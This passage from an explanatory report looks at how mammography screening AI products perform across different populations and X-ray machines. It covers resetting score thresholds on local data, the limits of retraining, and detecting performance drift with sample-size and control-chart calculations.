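Other products do not follow the same pattern. AuntMinnie's *Hologic touts research on AI breast cancer detection performance* reports a test of Hologic's software on 7,519 examinations, a third of them with cancer. Specificity was highest in Black women (61.2%) and lowest in Hispanic women (57.6%), but the researchers considered the groups statistically similar. At these specificities the software would flag about 40% of healthy women, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform at the stricter thresholds a screening programme would use.

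Oberije and colleagues tested Mia on 306,839 British examinations and concluded that using it as a second reader did not widen the gaps between groups. The vendor's researchers led the study, and only one of the three centres, in north London, provided ethnicity data. The researchers combined all women who were not White into one group, which could hide a pattern like the one at Duke. If false-positive rates were 14% for Black women and 7% for Asian women, the average for the London centre's mix of the two would be just under 10%, the same as for White women. As in the earlier test of Mia on four makes of machine, human readers' decisions also hid many of its errors.

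### A research model in Los Angeles

Some of the strongest evidence that a new population can weaken the ranking comes from software that is not a commercial product. In *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) tested open-source software that combines 11 models from the DREAM Challenge, a public competition. The competitors had trained their models on mammograms from Washington State, where the combined software had an AUC of 0.90. Its AUC was 0.92 in Sweden but only 0.85 in Los Angeles. When set to match the Los Angeles radiologists' specificity of 93.0%, the software found 54.7% of the cancers, compared with 82.6% for the radiologists.

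The software had performed adequately in a new country but not in another part of the United States. Hologic made the machines in all three places, so the manufacturer is probably not the cause, though models and settings may have differed. Differences among the women screened are a more obvious possible cause. About 41% of the Los Angeles examinations were of women who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or of another non-White or mixed background, whereas the two earlier populations were predominantly White.

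The subgroup results, however, are not clear evidence that ancestry explains the drop in AUC. They come from a version of the software that also received the radiologist's verdict, and its AUC was similar across racial and ethnic groups. Its specificity was lower than the radiologists' in Hispanic women (89.4% against 92.6%). The gap was much larger in women who had already had breast cancer, with a sensitivity of 59.6% for the software against 85.0% for the radiologists, and a specificity of 80.3% against 94.5%. The public collections most competitors had used usually excluded such women. However, their examinations made up only 6% of those in Los Angeles, probably too few to explain the whole drop.

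This version's sensitivity was 68.0% in dense breasts and 85.3% in other breasts, but the radiologists' sensitivity was also lower in dense breasts, by the same amount. The radiologist's verdict was part of the input, so the gaps between groups may have been larger for the software alone.

### First screens, recall habits and the mix of cancers

Radiologists recall more women at a first screen, when they have no earlier mammograms for comparison. In the Korean centres, they recalled 22.5% of women at the first digital mammogram, but 11.0% when first and later mammograms were counted together. Software that ignores earlier mammograms gives the same score whether or not a woman has had one, so it compares better with radiologists at first screens. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system had significantly higher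 specificity than the first reader in women attending for the first time.

In the Melbourne study of first screens, *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, Transpara gave its top score to 63 of the 67 cancers that radiologists had found. Radiologists recalled 728 women and Transpara gave 798 its top score, but only 265 women were in both groups, including those with the 63 cancers.

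The Melbourne researchers then counted only invasive cancers, and included those the radiologists had missed if experts could see at least faint signs of them on the first mammogram. Of these 67 cancers, Transpara found 59 and the radiologists 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out cancers with no visible signs makes both look more sensitive than they would in a study that counted every cancer diagnosed later.

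When researchers set the AI's threshold to match local readers, a programme's recall habits affect the AI's published results, though not its scores. In the earlier bell-curve example, with an AUC of 0.95, the AI's sensitivity would be 63% at the Danish first readers' specificity of 97.7%, and 80% at the Los Angeles radiologists' specificity of 93.0%.

The time between screens should have little effect on healthy women's scores. But with longer intervals, more cancers cause symptoms before the next screen, and others have longer to grow before screening detects them. This changes the mix of cancers, which can affect both the AUC and the sensitivity.

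An early test in China allows a rough estimate of how much tumour size matters. In *Validation of a deep learning mammography model*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested a DREAM Challenge entry trained on American and British mammograms on 2,533 cases, including 533 cancers, from a hospital in Henan province. The women had come with symptoms, and 64% of the tumours were larger than two centimetres. The AUC was 0.93, but it fell to 0.90, the same as in the competition, when the researchers resampled the cases to match tumour sizes in American screening.

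The result was an early sign that a model could work in a very different population without retraining. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was not a commercial product and women with symptoms differ from a screening population even when tumour size is matched.

Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024) tested Lunit's software in an actual screening programme, which invited women aged 40 to 69 in one district of Istanbul every two years (*Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*). The AUC was 0.896. Castelo Branco and colleagues list 0.853 for Türkiye, but that figure probably comes from an earlier, smaller study of the same programme. The software flagged 57 of 68 screen-detected cancers but only 15 of 29 interval cancers, so its overall sensitivity of 72.4% depends heavily on the proportion of each type.

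The Turkish results are less certain than the programme's size suggests. The researchers could analyse only 5,136 of its 22,621 mammograms because the archive system was outdated. Cancers were over-represented in this sample, at about 2% compared with 0.57% in the whole programme. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same mammograms on which they measured accuracy.

### Why "no disparity found" is often weak evidence

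Screening studies include thousands of healthy women in most subgroups but few women with cancer. They can therefore measure differences in false alarms fairly well, while large differences in missed cancers may go unnoticed. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in another, so that the software misses twice as many cancers in the second. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many cancers in each group:

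n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

At 8 cancers per 1,000, that takes about 25,000 women per group.

Few subgroups are that large. Ambinder and colleagues describe Transpara's sensitivity as "preserved" in women with clips because it flagged 18 of 20 cancers in this group at the lower of two thresholds, but the confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%. In Istanbul, Lunit's software flagged 11 of 12 cancers in the least dense breasts and 5 of 8 in the densest. Seker and colleagues found no significant difference, but with only eight cancers in the densest group, the true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere between about 25% and 91%.

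*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* also reports no significant difference by age, race or density, but it included only 202 patients and recommends larger studies. Even Google's large NHS study had few cancers in some groups.

### Women or machines?

Countries usually differ in both the women screened and the mammography machines used, so it is hard to tell which difference affected the AI's performance. Four tests of Lunit's software show that the two effects can be completely confounded.

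| | Southern Denmark | South Korea | Istanbul | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Aged 50–69, screened every two years | First digital screen, average age 43.5, 87% with dense breasts | Aged 40–69, screened every two years | Hospital patients, nearly two thirds with dense breasts |
| Machines | Siemens | 98% GE | Hologic | Mostly GE |
| Version | 1.1.7.1 | 1.1.7.2 | 1.1.7.1 | 1.1.7.2 |
| Threshold | 80.99 | 10 | 30.44 | 10 |
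| Sensitivity / specificity | 62.6% / 97.7% | 67.1% / 93.0% | 72.4% / 92.9% | 79% / 90% |

Specificity was almost the same in South Korea and Istanbul, although the threshold in Istanbul was three times as high, so healthy women in Istanbul must have had higher scores. They were probably older, but their mammograms also came from a different make of machine and were scored by a different version of the software. The archive problem may also have contributed.

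The Korean researchers report an AUC of 0.80 for young women with dense breasts in the vendor's home country. The software probably ranked these women's mammograms much better than that figure suggests, because 0.80 is the average of the sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. If the scores followed bell curves, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an AUC of about 0.91. This conversion is rough, since for Denmark it gives 0.95 instead of the measured 0.914.

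Breast density cannot explain the low Philips scores in the Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. Dense breasts were somewhat more common among women screened on the Philips machine (47.5%) than among those screened on the Siemens machine (41.6%), and in Norway higher density was associated with higher scores.

The bell-curve scale used to compare machines can also express differences between women. The calculation for the Duke results assumes that the software flagged about 10% of the comparison group.

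| Comparison | False-positive rates | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|
| ProFound AI, White and Black women | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.2 |
| ProFound AI, ages 51–60 and 71–80 | Odds 1.9 times as high | 0.3 |
| ProFound AI, Siemens and Philips machines | 23.1% and 4.6% | 0.95 |
| Transpara, least dense and densest breasts | 7.0% and 12.8% | 0.3 |
| Transpara, no earlier procedure and biopsy clip | 2.7% and 6.2% | 0.4 |
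| Transpara, Siemens and Hologic machines | 13.6% and 10.3% | 0.2 |

The make of mammography machine affected ProFound AI's performance far more than the woman's age or race did, but Philips machines were probably rare in its training data. Transpara had been trained on both makes in the comparison, and breast density and biopsy clips affected its performance at least as much as the make of machine did.

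These rows compare extremes, though, and whole populations differ less. If Transpara's flagging rate for each density grade in Norway also applied to the Korean density mix, the overall rate would rise only from 10.5% to about 12.1%, a shift of less than 0.1. No country has only women with extremely dense breasts, although one can easily use a single make of machine. The point that populations differ less than the extremes is also weaker for ancestry, which can differ almost completely between two countries.

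An unfamiliar machine is therefore probably a greater risk to the threshold than an unfamiliar population. For ranking, the evidence suggests that the population matters more. Transpara's AUC differed by 0.01 between Siemens and Hologic machines, while Lunit's differed by 0.12 between the least dense and densest breasts in British Columbia. The DREAM software's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in Los Angeles, although the machines' manufacturer was the same. A programme whose machines were well represented in the training data still has reason to check the ranking if the women it screens are much younger than those in earlier tests, have denser breasts, or are more likely to have had breast cancer.

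## What can resetting the threshold on local data repair?

When an unfamiliar mammography machine raises or lowers every woman's score, a programme can compensate by moving the threshold. This works well as long as the software still ranks women with cancer above healthy women. If the ranking has also worsened, a new threshold can only reduce false alarms by missing more cancers, or find more cancers by raising more false alarms.

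### Setting a threshold, step by step

The programme runs the frozen system on a sample of its own past examinations, taken on the machines and software versions it uses now. It then chooses a target, such as flagging 5% of women without cancer, and finds the score threshold that meets it. If the sample includes 2,000 women without cancer, 5% is 100 women, so the threshold is the 100th-highest score among them. Finally, the programme applies this threshold to women whose scores were not used to choose it and checks that the result is close to the target.

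In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers set the threshold of Google's system separately for each of five NHS services. They used earlier mammograms of women outside the main test and chose the most sensitive threshold that each service could cope with. In the main test, the system recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first readers.

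Recall rate is the easiest target because a busy service can measure it within days, without waiting for outcomes. Google's researchers used it for this reason when they adjusted thresholds during live running in London. But reaching a target recall rate doesn't show that the flagged women have cancer, since a threshold could be set so that even random scores flagged 5% of women.

Setting the threshold by specificity requires follow-up to confirm that the women counted as healthy had no cancer. It gives nearly the same threshold as setting it by the share of all women flagged, because more than 99% of screened women have no cancer. In the earlier bell-curve example, the software flags 5% of healthy women and 5.6% of all women.

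A sensitivity target is closer to what a programme cares about, but setting one requires many cancers, and its meaning depends on the length of follow-up. Schurz and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the same Swedish double reading over four follow-up periods. It was 93% when they counted cancers diagnosed within 12 months, 73% within 24, 54% within 36 and 33% within 48. A target of 90% would therefore be slightly below the sensitivity of double reading at 12 months but far above it at 36 months.

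Schurz and colleagues recommend a period of 36 months because the software and the radiologists performed about equally well at that length, while shorter periods favoured the radiologists. But equal performance does not show that 36 months is fair unless the two are already known to be equally good.

Some researchers combine sensitivity and specificity, as Kheiron did in Aberdeen by making them equal. In the bell-curve example, that rule lowers the threshold until both are 88%. Compared with the threshold that flags 5% of healthy women, the software then flags ten more cancers per 10,000 women and raises about 710 more false alarms, or roughly 70 for each extra cancer. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* proposes a measure for mammography AI that makes this exchange explicit. In its usual form, net benefit is:

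Net benefit = (TP − w × FP) ÷ N

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one detected cancer. A programme willing to accept up to 50 false alarms per extra cancer detected would set w at 1/50 and keep the stricter threshold, while a programme willing to accept up to 100 would choose the looser threshold. Local data can show how many false alarms the looser threshold adds for each extra cancer it detects, but the programme still has to decide how many it will accept.

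### How many women it takes

A threshold from a sample is only as good as the sample is large. For a proportion p measured on n women, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A false-positive rate of 5% measured on 2,000 normal examinations has a margin of error of about one percentage point, while a sensitivity of 90% measured on 50 cancers has a margin of about eight points. The table assumes 8 cancers per 1,000 women.

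| Examinations in the sample | Cancers | Margin for a 5% false-positive rate | Margin for a 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 | ±1.0 points | ±15 points |
| 6,250 | 50 | ±0.5 points | ±8 points |
| 25,000 | 200 | ±0.3 points | ±4 points |

In a service that screens 50,000 women a year, each percentage point in the false-alarm rate means about 500 false alarms, so the difference between 4% and 6% is about 1,000.

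Uncertainty about sensitivity matters more when the threshold is set to reach a target sensitivity. With 50 cancers, the threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the five or six lowest-scoring ones. An exact calculation, which is better than the formula for small numbers, gives a range of 78% to 97% for the true sensitivity. On the bell curves, that range corresponds to flagging between 6% and 31% of healthy women. A programme with few cancers does better to set the threshold by the false-positive rate and use its cancers to check the resulting sensitivity.

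A programme can use a larger sample without running the software on everyone. Schurz and colleagues compared all 40,889 Swedish examinations from 2017 with a sample that kept the 867 cancers but only 4,334 of the healthy women. Once they weighted the healthy women more heavily to restore the true proportions, the sample gave nearly the same accuracy figures as the full set, with an eighth of the examinations.

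The sample size must be the number of women, not the number of images. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, point out that images from the same examination are not independent, so counting them separately makes a result look more certain than it is. Their Canadian data had 149 women with cancer and 337 images of affected breasts. For a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is ±4.8 points when counting women, but only ±3.2 points when counting images.

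Their own work is on an academic model that picks out mammograms no radiologist would need to read. They measure its safety by the upper limit, at 99% confidence, on the cancer rate among the women it clears. A small sample makes it hard to show a low limit. If the software clears 500 women and none has cancer, the limit is still 9.2 per 1,000, higher than the cancer rate in the whole invented programme. To bring the limit below 1 per 1,000, the software would have to clear about 4,600 women without missing a cancer.

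### One threshold or several

In St. Gallen, setting a separate threshold for each of the three machines reduced the share of flagged mammograms by about a third, although the Philips results stayed poor. A single threshold for a whole screening service can be too coarse even when all its machines come from one maker. For both Google's system and Mia, one threshold for all Hologic machines would have been wrong. At the NHS services that tested Google's system, it recalled 6.3% of women on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia but 10.9% on the newer Selenia Dimensions. In Aberdeen, the Dimensions was also the model on which Mia's preset threshold failed.

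Dividing the data, however, makes each estimate less precise. If a service has 200 cancers spread evenly over five combinations of machine and software version, each combination has 40, and the margin of error for a 90% sensitivity grows from four percentage points to nine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found so many versions and settings in Britain that a threshold for each would be impractical, but many of the differences may not affect AI scores. A service could first compare the scores of healthy women across its machines and set separate thresholds only where the scores clearly differ.

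Using several thresholds also complicates the technical set-up, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, which suggests that programmes might prefer to use a single threshold and make their machines more alike.

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes adjusting the scores instead of the threshold. The method is the one the Istanbul researchers used to adjust pixel brightness, applied to case scores. If 95% of women on the reference machine score below 0.30, and 95% on a new machine score below 0.45, then a score of 0.45 on the new machine becomes 0.30. Repeating this along the whole scale gives each machine its own conversion, so that a score means much the same on all of them. The conversion can be worked out without knowing which women had cancer.

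A team led from Kheiron and Imperial College London tried resetting the threshold on local data with a research model trained on British mammograms. They first set the threshold on images from British Hologic machines, then ran the model on images from three other makes. Resetting the threshold raised the Youden index from 0.30 to 0.65 on IMS Giotto images from Hungary. The index barely changed on British images, going from 0.60 to 0.59 for Siemens and staying at 0.64 for GE, because the wrong threshold had mostly traded sensitivity for specificity. Resetting restored the intended balance between the two on all three makes but left the AUC unchanged.

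About 250 examinations from a new machine were enough to reset the threshold for equal sensitivity and specificity. A programme with a stricter target would need more, because with 250 women, a false-positive rate of 5% has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points.

The method also assumes that both machines screen similar groups of women. If the new machine is in a clinic whose patients are older and more often have cancer, their scores should be higher, and the adjustment would wrongly lower them. Roschewitz and colleagues restrict the method to changes in how the images are made, and advise against using it automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown.

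### Deliberately wrong thresholds in Sweden

Programmes rarely find out what a badly chosen threshold would have done to them, but Schurz and colleagues simulated it on a Swedish platform called VAI-B (validation of AI for breast imaging). Cossío, Schurz and colleagues (2023) describe the platform in *VAI-B*. Hospitals in three regions replace the women's identities with codes and upload the images to a private cloud. The vendors' software runs there without giving vendors access to the images or hospitals access to the source code. Cancer diagnoses from the national register stay on a separate server at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. The platform is permanent, so vendors can test each new version of their software on it.

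The simulation covered Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.7.2, Vara 2.1 and MammoScreen 2.1.0, which is made by the French company Therapixel. The main sample had 7,790 examinations of women who developed cancer within three years and 38,509 of women who did not, all aged 40 to 74 and screened between 2008 and April 2019. For each product, the researchers chose the threshold at which it would detect as many cancers as double reading. They then repeated this on deliberately unrepresentative samples and applied the resulting thresholds to the women those samples should have represented.

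The worst errors came from differences between makes of X-ray machine. The table shows the change compared with a threshold set for the correct make. The results do not identify the individual products.

| Product | GE threshold on Philips images: cancers detected | GE threshold on Philips images: false positives | Philips threshold on GE images: cancers detected | Philips threshold on GE images: false positives |
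|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | +33% | +442% | −30% | −78% |
| AI-2 | +11% | +63% | −13% | −39% |
| AI-3 | +33% | +436% | −33% | −70% |

An increase of 442% means 5.4 times as many false positives. If the right threshold flagged 3% of healthy women on Philips machines, the threshold set on GE images would flag 16%. On the bell-curve scale, that is a shift of 0.9 standard deviations, about as large as the one between Siemens and Philips in St. Gallen. A threshold that is too high is harder to notice and makes the software miss up to a third of the cancers it should have flagged.

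The swap affected AI-2 much less than the other two products, so the size of the problem depends on the product. The direction of the problem also varies by product. In Sweden, the threshold from GE images was too low for Philips images, whereas in St. Gallen, ProFound AI needed a lower threshold for Philips images than for GE images. A programme therefore cannot adopt a rule such as "lower the threshold for Philips" from users of another product.

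Schurz and colleagues also set thresholds using subsets of the data defined by age, breast density or year, aiming each time for 58% sensitivity. The next table gives ranges across the three products. Its last column shows the sensitivity each threshold reached in the full sample, calculated from the study's detailed counts.

| Sample behind the threshold | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives | Sensitivity reached |
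|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 40–49 | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% | 65% to 74% |
| Ages 50–69 | +6% to +7% | +26% to +37% | 58% |
| Ages 70–74 | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% | 50% to 53% |
| Less dense breasts (A and B) | +1% to +7% | +4% to +36% | 55% to 58% |
| Denser breasts (C and D) | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% | 59% to 63% |
| All densities except D | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% | 58% |
| Cancers from 2008–2012, healthy women from 2015–2019 | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% | 53% to 55% |
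| Cancers from 2015–2019, healthy women from 2008–2012 | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% | 64% to 65% |

Some of the published changes look odd, because detection increased whether the threshold came from women with less dense breasts, women with denser breasts, or everyone except the few with extremely dense breasts. The weighting seems to explain this. Every threshold had the same target of 4.08 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations. The full sample had 7.5 cancers per 1,000 after weighting, so its threshold had to be low enough to flag 54% of them. The unrepresentative samples had only 7.0 per 1,000, so their thresholds had to flag 58%. This difference alone would raise detection by 7% or 8%, even in a sample with the right mix of women.

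The thresholds' results make more sense when compared with the 58% sensitivity they were set to achieve. Density made little difference, and leaving out category D made almost none. For ages 50 to 69, all three products came within a percentage point of the target. This result is the most useful for a programme adopting a threshold from abroad, since Denmark and Norway screen that age group and Sweden starts at 40. The weighting cannot explain the effect of the machines, which was far larger and went in both directions.

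The threshold was set to detect a target number of cancers, so only the women with cancer affected it. For AI-1, a threshold based on cancers in women up to 55 raised detection by 15.5% whether the healthy women in the sample were young or old. The age mismatch in samples that pair young women with cancer and older healthy women therefore matters less than it seems to. A programme that aims for a false-positive rate instead needs a representative sample of healthy women, who are much easier to find than women with cancer.

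The swap between GE and Philips is the most realistic of the mismatches. One of the three regions used Philips machines and the other two used GE, so a region could have made this mistake by copying its neighbour's threshold. The mismatch in years could also happen by accident, because researchers often need a long period to collect enough cancers. Its effect is partly due to the machines, since GE's newer Senographe Pristina took the images for 887 of the 1,945 later cancers and none of the earlier ones. The age mismatch is less realistic, because hardly anyone would set a whole programme's threshold using only women in their forties.

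All the data came from Sweden, and the product versions are now old. The exact percentages will not hold elsewhere, but equipment can easily differ more between countries than between Swedish regions.

### What no threshold can repair

The ROC curve plots a system's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. Resetting the threshold selects another point on the same curve but cannot raise the curve, which would require the system to rank mammograms with cancer above those without it more reliably.

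The product in Western Australia had an AUC of 0.83. In a bell-curve model that reproduces its results, raising the threshold to match the radiologists' specificity of 97% would reduce its sensitivity from 67% to about 30%. The programme could have quickly lowered the false-alarm rate to the radiologists' level, but the software would then have missed more than half the cancers it was flagging.

Academic models have shown a clearer drop than most commercial products in their ability to rank women with cancer above women without it when used abroad. Researchers in South Australia tested two versions of an openly available model from New York University on mammograms from the state's screening programme. One version used only the four images, while the other also used heatmaps in which a second network marks suspicious areas. The test set had 469 women with cancer, 44 with benign lesions and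 490 healthy women of matching ages.

| AUC | Images only | Images and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| New York, original weights | 0.830 | 0.886 |
| South Australia, original weights | 0.758 | 0.845 |
| South Australia, after retraining from those weights | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| South Australia, trained from scratch on local data | 0.658 | 0.859 |

Retraining brought the simpler version almost back to its New York level. The better version gained less than two points, which could be due to chance. Its heatmaps had already made up most of the difference, although nobody had retrained the network that produced them.

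One possible cause of the original loss is the difference in machines, since the New York images came from Siemens and Hologic machines and the Australian ones from Sectra and Philips. Image size also contributed, as the model did better when the researchers shrank the Australian images to about the size of the American ones. Resizing requires neither a new threshold nor new weights. Matching by age may also have made the test harder, because older women more often have cancer and matching removes the advantage a model can gain from detecting signs of age in the breast.

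Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, report a worse failure. They ran four published models on mammograms from Tampere, Finland, of 191 women with screen-detected cancer and 191 healthy women matched for age and machine. The AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, while the models' developers had reported 0.88 to 0.95. Two of the models had an AUC of 0.57, at which a threshold that flags 5% of healthy women would catch about 8% of the cancers.

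These figures probably overstate how much accuracy the models lost in the move to Finland. The developers had scored whole examinations, but Pertuz and colleagues made every model score one image at a time. One of the four appears to be the New York model with heatmaps, because both have a reported original AUC of 0.886. Its AUC was 0.845 in South Australia and 0.57 in Tampere. A difference that large between two foreign programmes is more likely to come from how the researchers ran the model than from differences in the women or the machines.

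Commercial products have mostly kept AUCs above 0.9 abroad, so when one performs poorly there, the threshold is usually the first thing to check. A programme can do this by measuring sensitivity at the specificity it needs. If no threshold gives an acceptable result on a reasonable number of local cancers, resetting the threshold cannot fix the problem.

### What retraining would cost

A hospital normally cannot retrain a commercial product because it does not have the weights. The vendor would have to do it, with far more local data than resetting a threshold requires. The South Australian researchers retrained on about 2,000 women with cancer and slightly more without, drawn from seven years of statewide screening. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, a programme would have to screen about 250,000 women to find that many with cancer. It would also need to set aside data from other women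 for testing, as the researchers did.

More local training does not guarantee a better model either, as Garrucho and colleagues found in their mass-detection experiments. Any retraining also changes the scores, so the programme has to recalibrate the threshold afterwards.

Both kinds of change can raise regulatory questions. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for managing radiology AI throughout its use, treats resetting the threshold as routine maintenance, done with regular audits and the agreement of medical leaders, but notes that regulations in some places rule out fully automatic, continuous recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues raise a similar issue with their score adjustment, because regulators expect strict control over any change to an approved device. Vendors can agree in advance on a protocol for specified changes, and a threshold that moves within a stated range is easier to specify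 than a new set of weights.

Retraining also weakens the evidence for the product. The Norwegian test on a million examinations measured how one set of weights ranks mammograms. A programme that changes the threshold can still rely on that result and has to measure only the new sensitivity and specificity. If the vendor retrains the model, the new version may be better, but the Norwegian test did not evaluate it. If every country had its own version, each would need its own large validation, and a failure found in one would be weaker evidence of a problem in the others.

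Google's researchers expect that changing the threshold can compensate for moderate shifts in the data, but that substantial changes in how machines produce images may require retraining. The Swedish and British results support trying the threshold first, even when the false-positive rate is several times too high. A high false-positive rate is a poor guide to whether retraining is necessary. In Aberdeen, Mia would have recalled nearly half the women, even though its AUC of 0.95 shows that it distinguished well between women with and without cancer.

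## How does performance drift after validation, and can a programme detect it?

A threshold suits the mammograms that a programme used to set it, but the machines, the software and the women being screened all keep changing after validation ends. In London, Google's system flagged more than twice as many women as the first readers did, although its weights had not changed and its thresholds had been set on earlier mammograms from the same services.

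### What changes after the test

Screening services replace their mammography machines. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* breaks down a British collection of 40,204 examinations, at least 55% of which came from the Hologic Lorad Selenia. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in 2023 and early 2024, and none of them was a Lorad Selenia. A good result on such a collection therefore mostly shows how an AI performs on images from a machine that the audited services no longer use.

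Software upgrades to the X-ray machines can also change the AI's performance, and one in Aberdeen roughly tripled Mia's recall rate. According to the audit, manufacturers' notes on their updates are not always complete, and a service sometimes cannot go back to the old version if an update disrupts the AI. AI vendors also release new versions of their products.

The women attending may change, for instance when more come for the first time or when delays between screens give cancers longer to grow. Readers can become stricter or more lenient, which changes the human results a programme compares the AI with.

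Some failures don't show up in accuracy figures. During the live test of Mia in Aberdeen, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching the software. De Vries and colleagues found that cancer was as common in these women as in the others. The AI's accuracy figures would therefore have looked normal, and only a count of missing results could have revealed the fault.

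### Google's system on mammograms from 2015 and 2016

The clearest example of drift comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested version 1.2 of Google's system in two parts. The retrospective part covered 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five British services. Most of the women had attended in 2015 or 2016.

Google had trained earlier versions of the system partly on British mammograms, and two of the five services had supplied images for training or for setting thresholds. The researchers replaced any women whose images Google had already used. The study therefore tests the system on new women, in new years and at some new services, but not in a new country.

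The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first readers, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. It flagged about 210 more of the 2,001 cancers than they did and about 1,030 more healthy women, or about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer.

Both sensitivities look low because the 39-month follow-up added 336 interval cancers and 789 next-round cancers. The system flagged 91.3% of the screen-detected cancers but about a quarter of the other two kinds. Among the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% and the exact lesion in 58%, so it marked the exact lesion in about one in seven of all interval cancers.

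The researchers also simulated using the system as a second reader. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though arbitration reads rose by 60%. The programme would have found 18% to 20% more cancers.

They then checked whether the system could be more than five percentage points worse than the first readers in any group defined by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density. Its specificity passed in every group, and its sensitivity passed in all but two. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the system was 7 points more sensitive than the readers, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points less sensitive, a difference of one woman among the 21 with cancer.

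These failures reflect small samples more than they indicate bias. The researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group.

### The same system in 2023

In the second part, the system scored new mammograms at 12 sites of two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, but nobody used its results in the women's care. The researchers analysed 9,266 examinations, 73 of them with cancer. They had set the first thresholds using data from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, they compared the AI's recall rate with the first readers' and adjusted the thresholds.

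| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First readers, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First readers, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first readers. The adjustment achieved this at the first service. At the second, after one adjustment based on two weeks of data, the AI's recall rate was still 5.3 points above the first readers' rate.

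In the retrospective data, the system had already recalled 10.9% of women on the newer Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on the Lorad Selenia. About two thirds of the examinations came from the older model and only 4% from the newer one, so the overall rate of 6.5% barely reflected the higher rate on the Dimensions. The researchers name the introduction of the Dimensions as one source of drift in London, and 10.9% is close to the rates they saw there in 2023. A forecast based on the machines in use there in 2023 would have been much more accurate than one based on the overall average.

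The shift in scores behind this was modest. On the bell-curve scale used in earlier sections, a rise from 6.3% to 10.9% requires a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, a third of the gap between Siemens and Philips machines in St. Gallen. That shift would still nearly double the number of women recalled.

The machines were probably not the only cause. The human readers had become more specific since 2016, especially at the second service, which made the AI look worse by comparison. Cancer was also more common in the weeks after the adjustment than in the weeks before, so the two periods are not perfectly comparable.

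The AUC per breast was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. With 73 cancers, the margin of error is about 0.02, small enough to rule out a large drop in how well the system ranks breasts with cancer above those without. But the AUC covers only cancers diagnosed within three months, so the system could have become worse at flagging future interval cancers without any change in this figure.

### What 1,000 screens a week can show

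Suppose that a service screens 1,000 women a week, 8 of whom have cancer, and that it knows from its validation what recall rate and sensitivity to expect from the AI. It wants an 80% chance of noticing that a proportion has moved from p₀ to p₁, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of observations it needs is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

All screened women count towards the recall rate, but only those with cancer count towards sensitivity. The last row of the table assumes 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

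| Change in the AI's results | Observations needed | Time at 1,000 screens a week |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate rises from 5% to 8% | 480 women | Half a week |
| Recall rate rises from 5% to 6% | 3,900 women | 4 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 86 cancers | 11 weeks |
| The same fall, in a group with a tenth of the women | 86 cancers | 2 years |
| Share of interval cancers flagged falls from 25% to 15% | 130 interval cancers | 10 months of screening, then up to 3 years of waiting |

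The service needs only 86 cancers here, compared with 196 per group in the earlier subgroup calculation, because it is comparing one new figure with a known one. By the time it has collected 86, the AI will have missed about nine more cancers than expected.

Eleven weeks is also optimistic, because diagnosis takes time and a cancer enters the count only if someone finds it. If the AI and the human reader both miss a cancer, the service learns of it months or years later, when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screen. Until then, the service can measure only the share of known cancers that the AI flagged.

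Recall rate is the usual proxy for performance because it needs no diagnoses and every woman screened counts towards it. A service still has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Testing for a change every week at the 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms a year. Control charts, used in factories to detect production faults, often set the limit at three standard deviations from the expected value. For a service that screens 1,000 women a week and expects to recall 5% of them, that limit is 71 recalls in a week. If the true rate rose to 8%, recalls would reach the limit in the first week about 87% of the time. If it stayed at 5%, they would reach it by chance less than once in five years.

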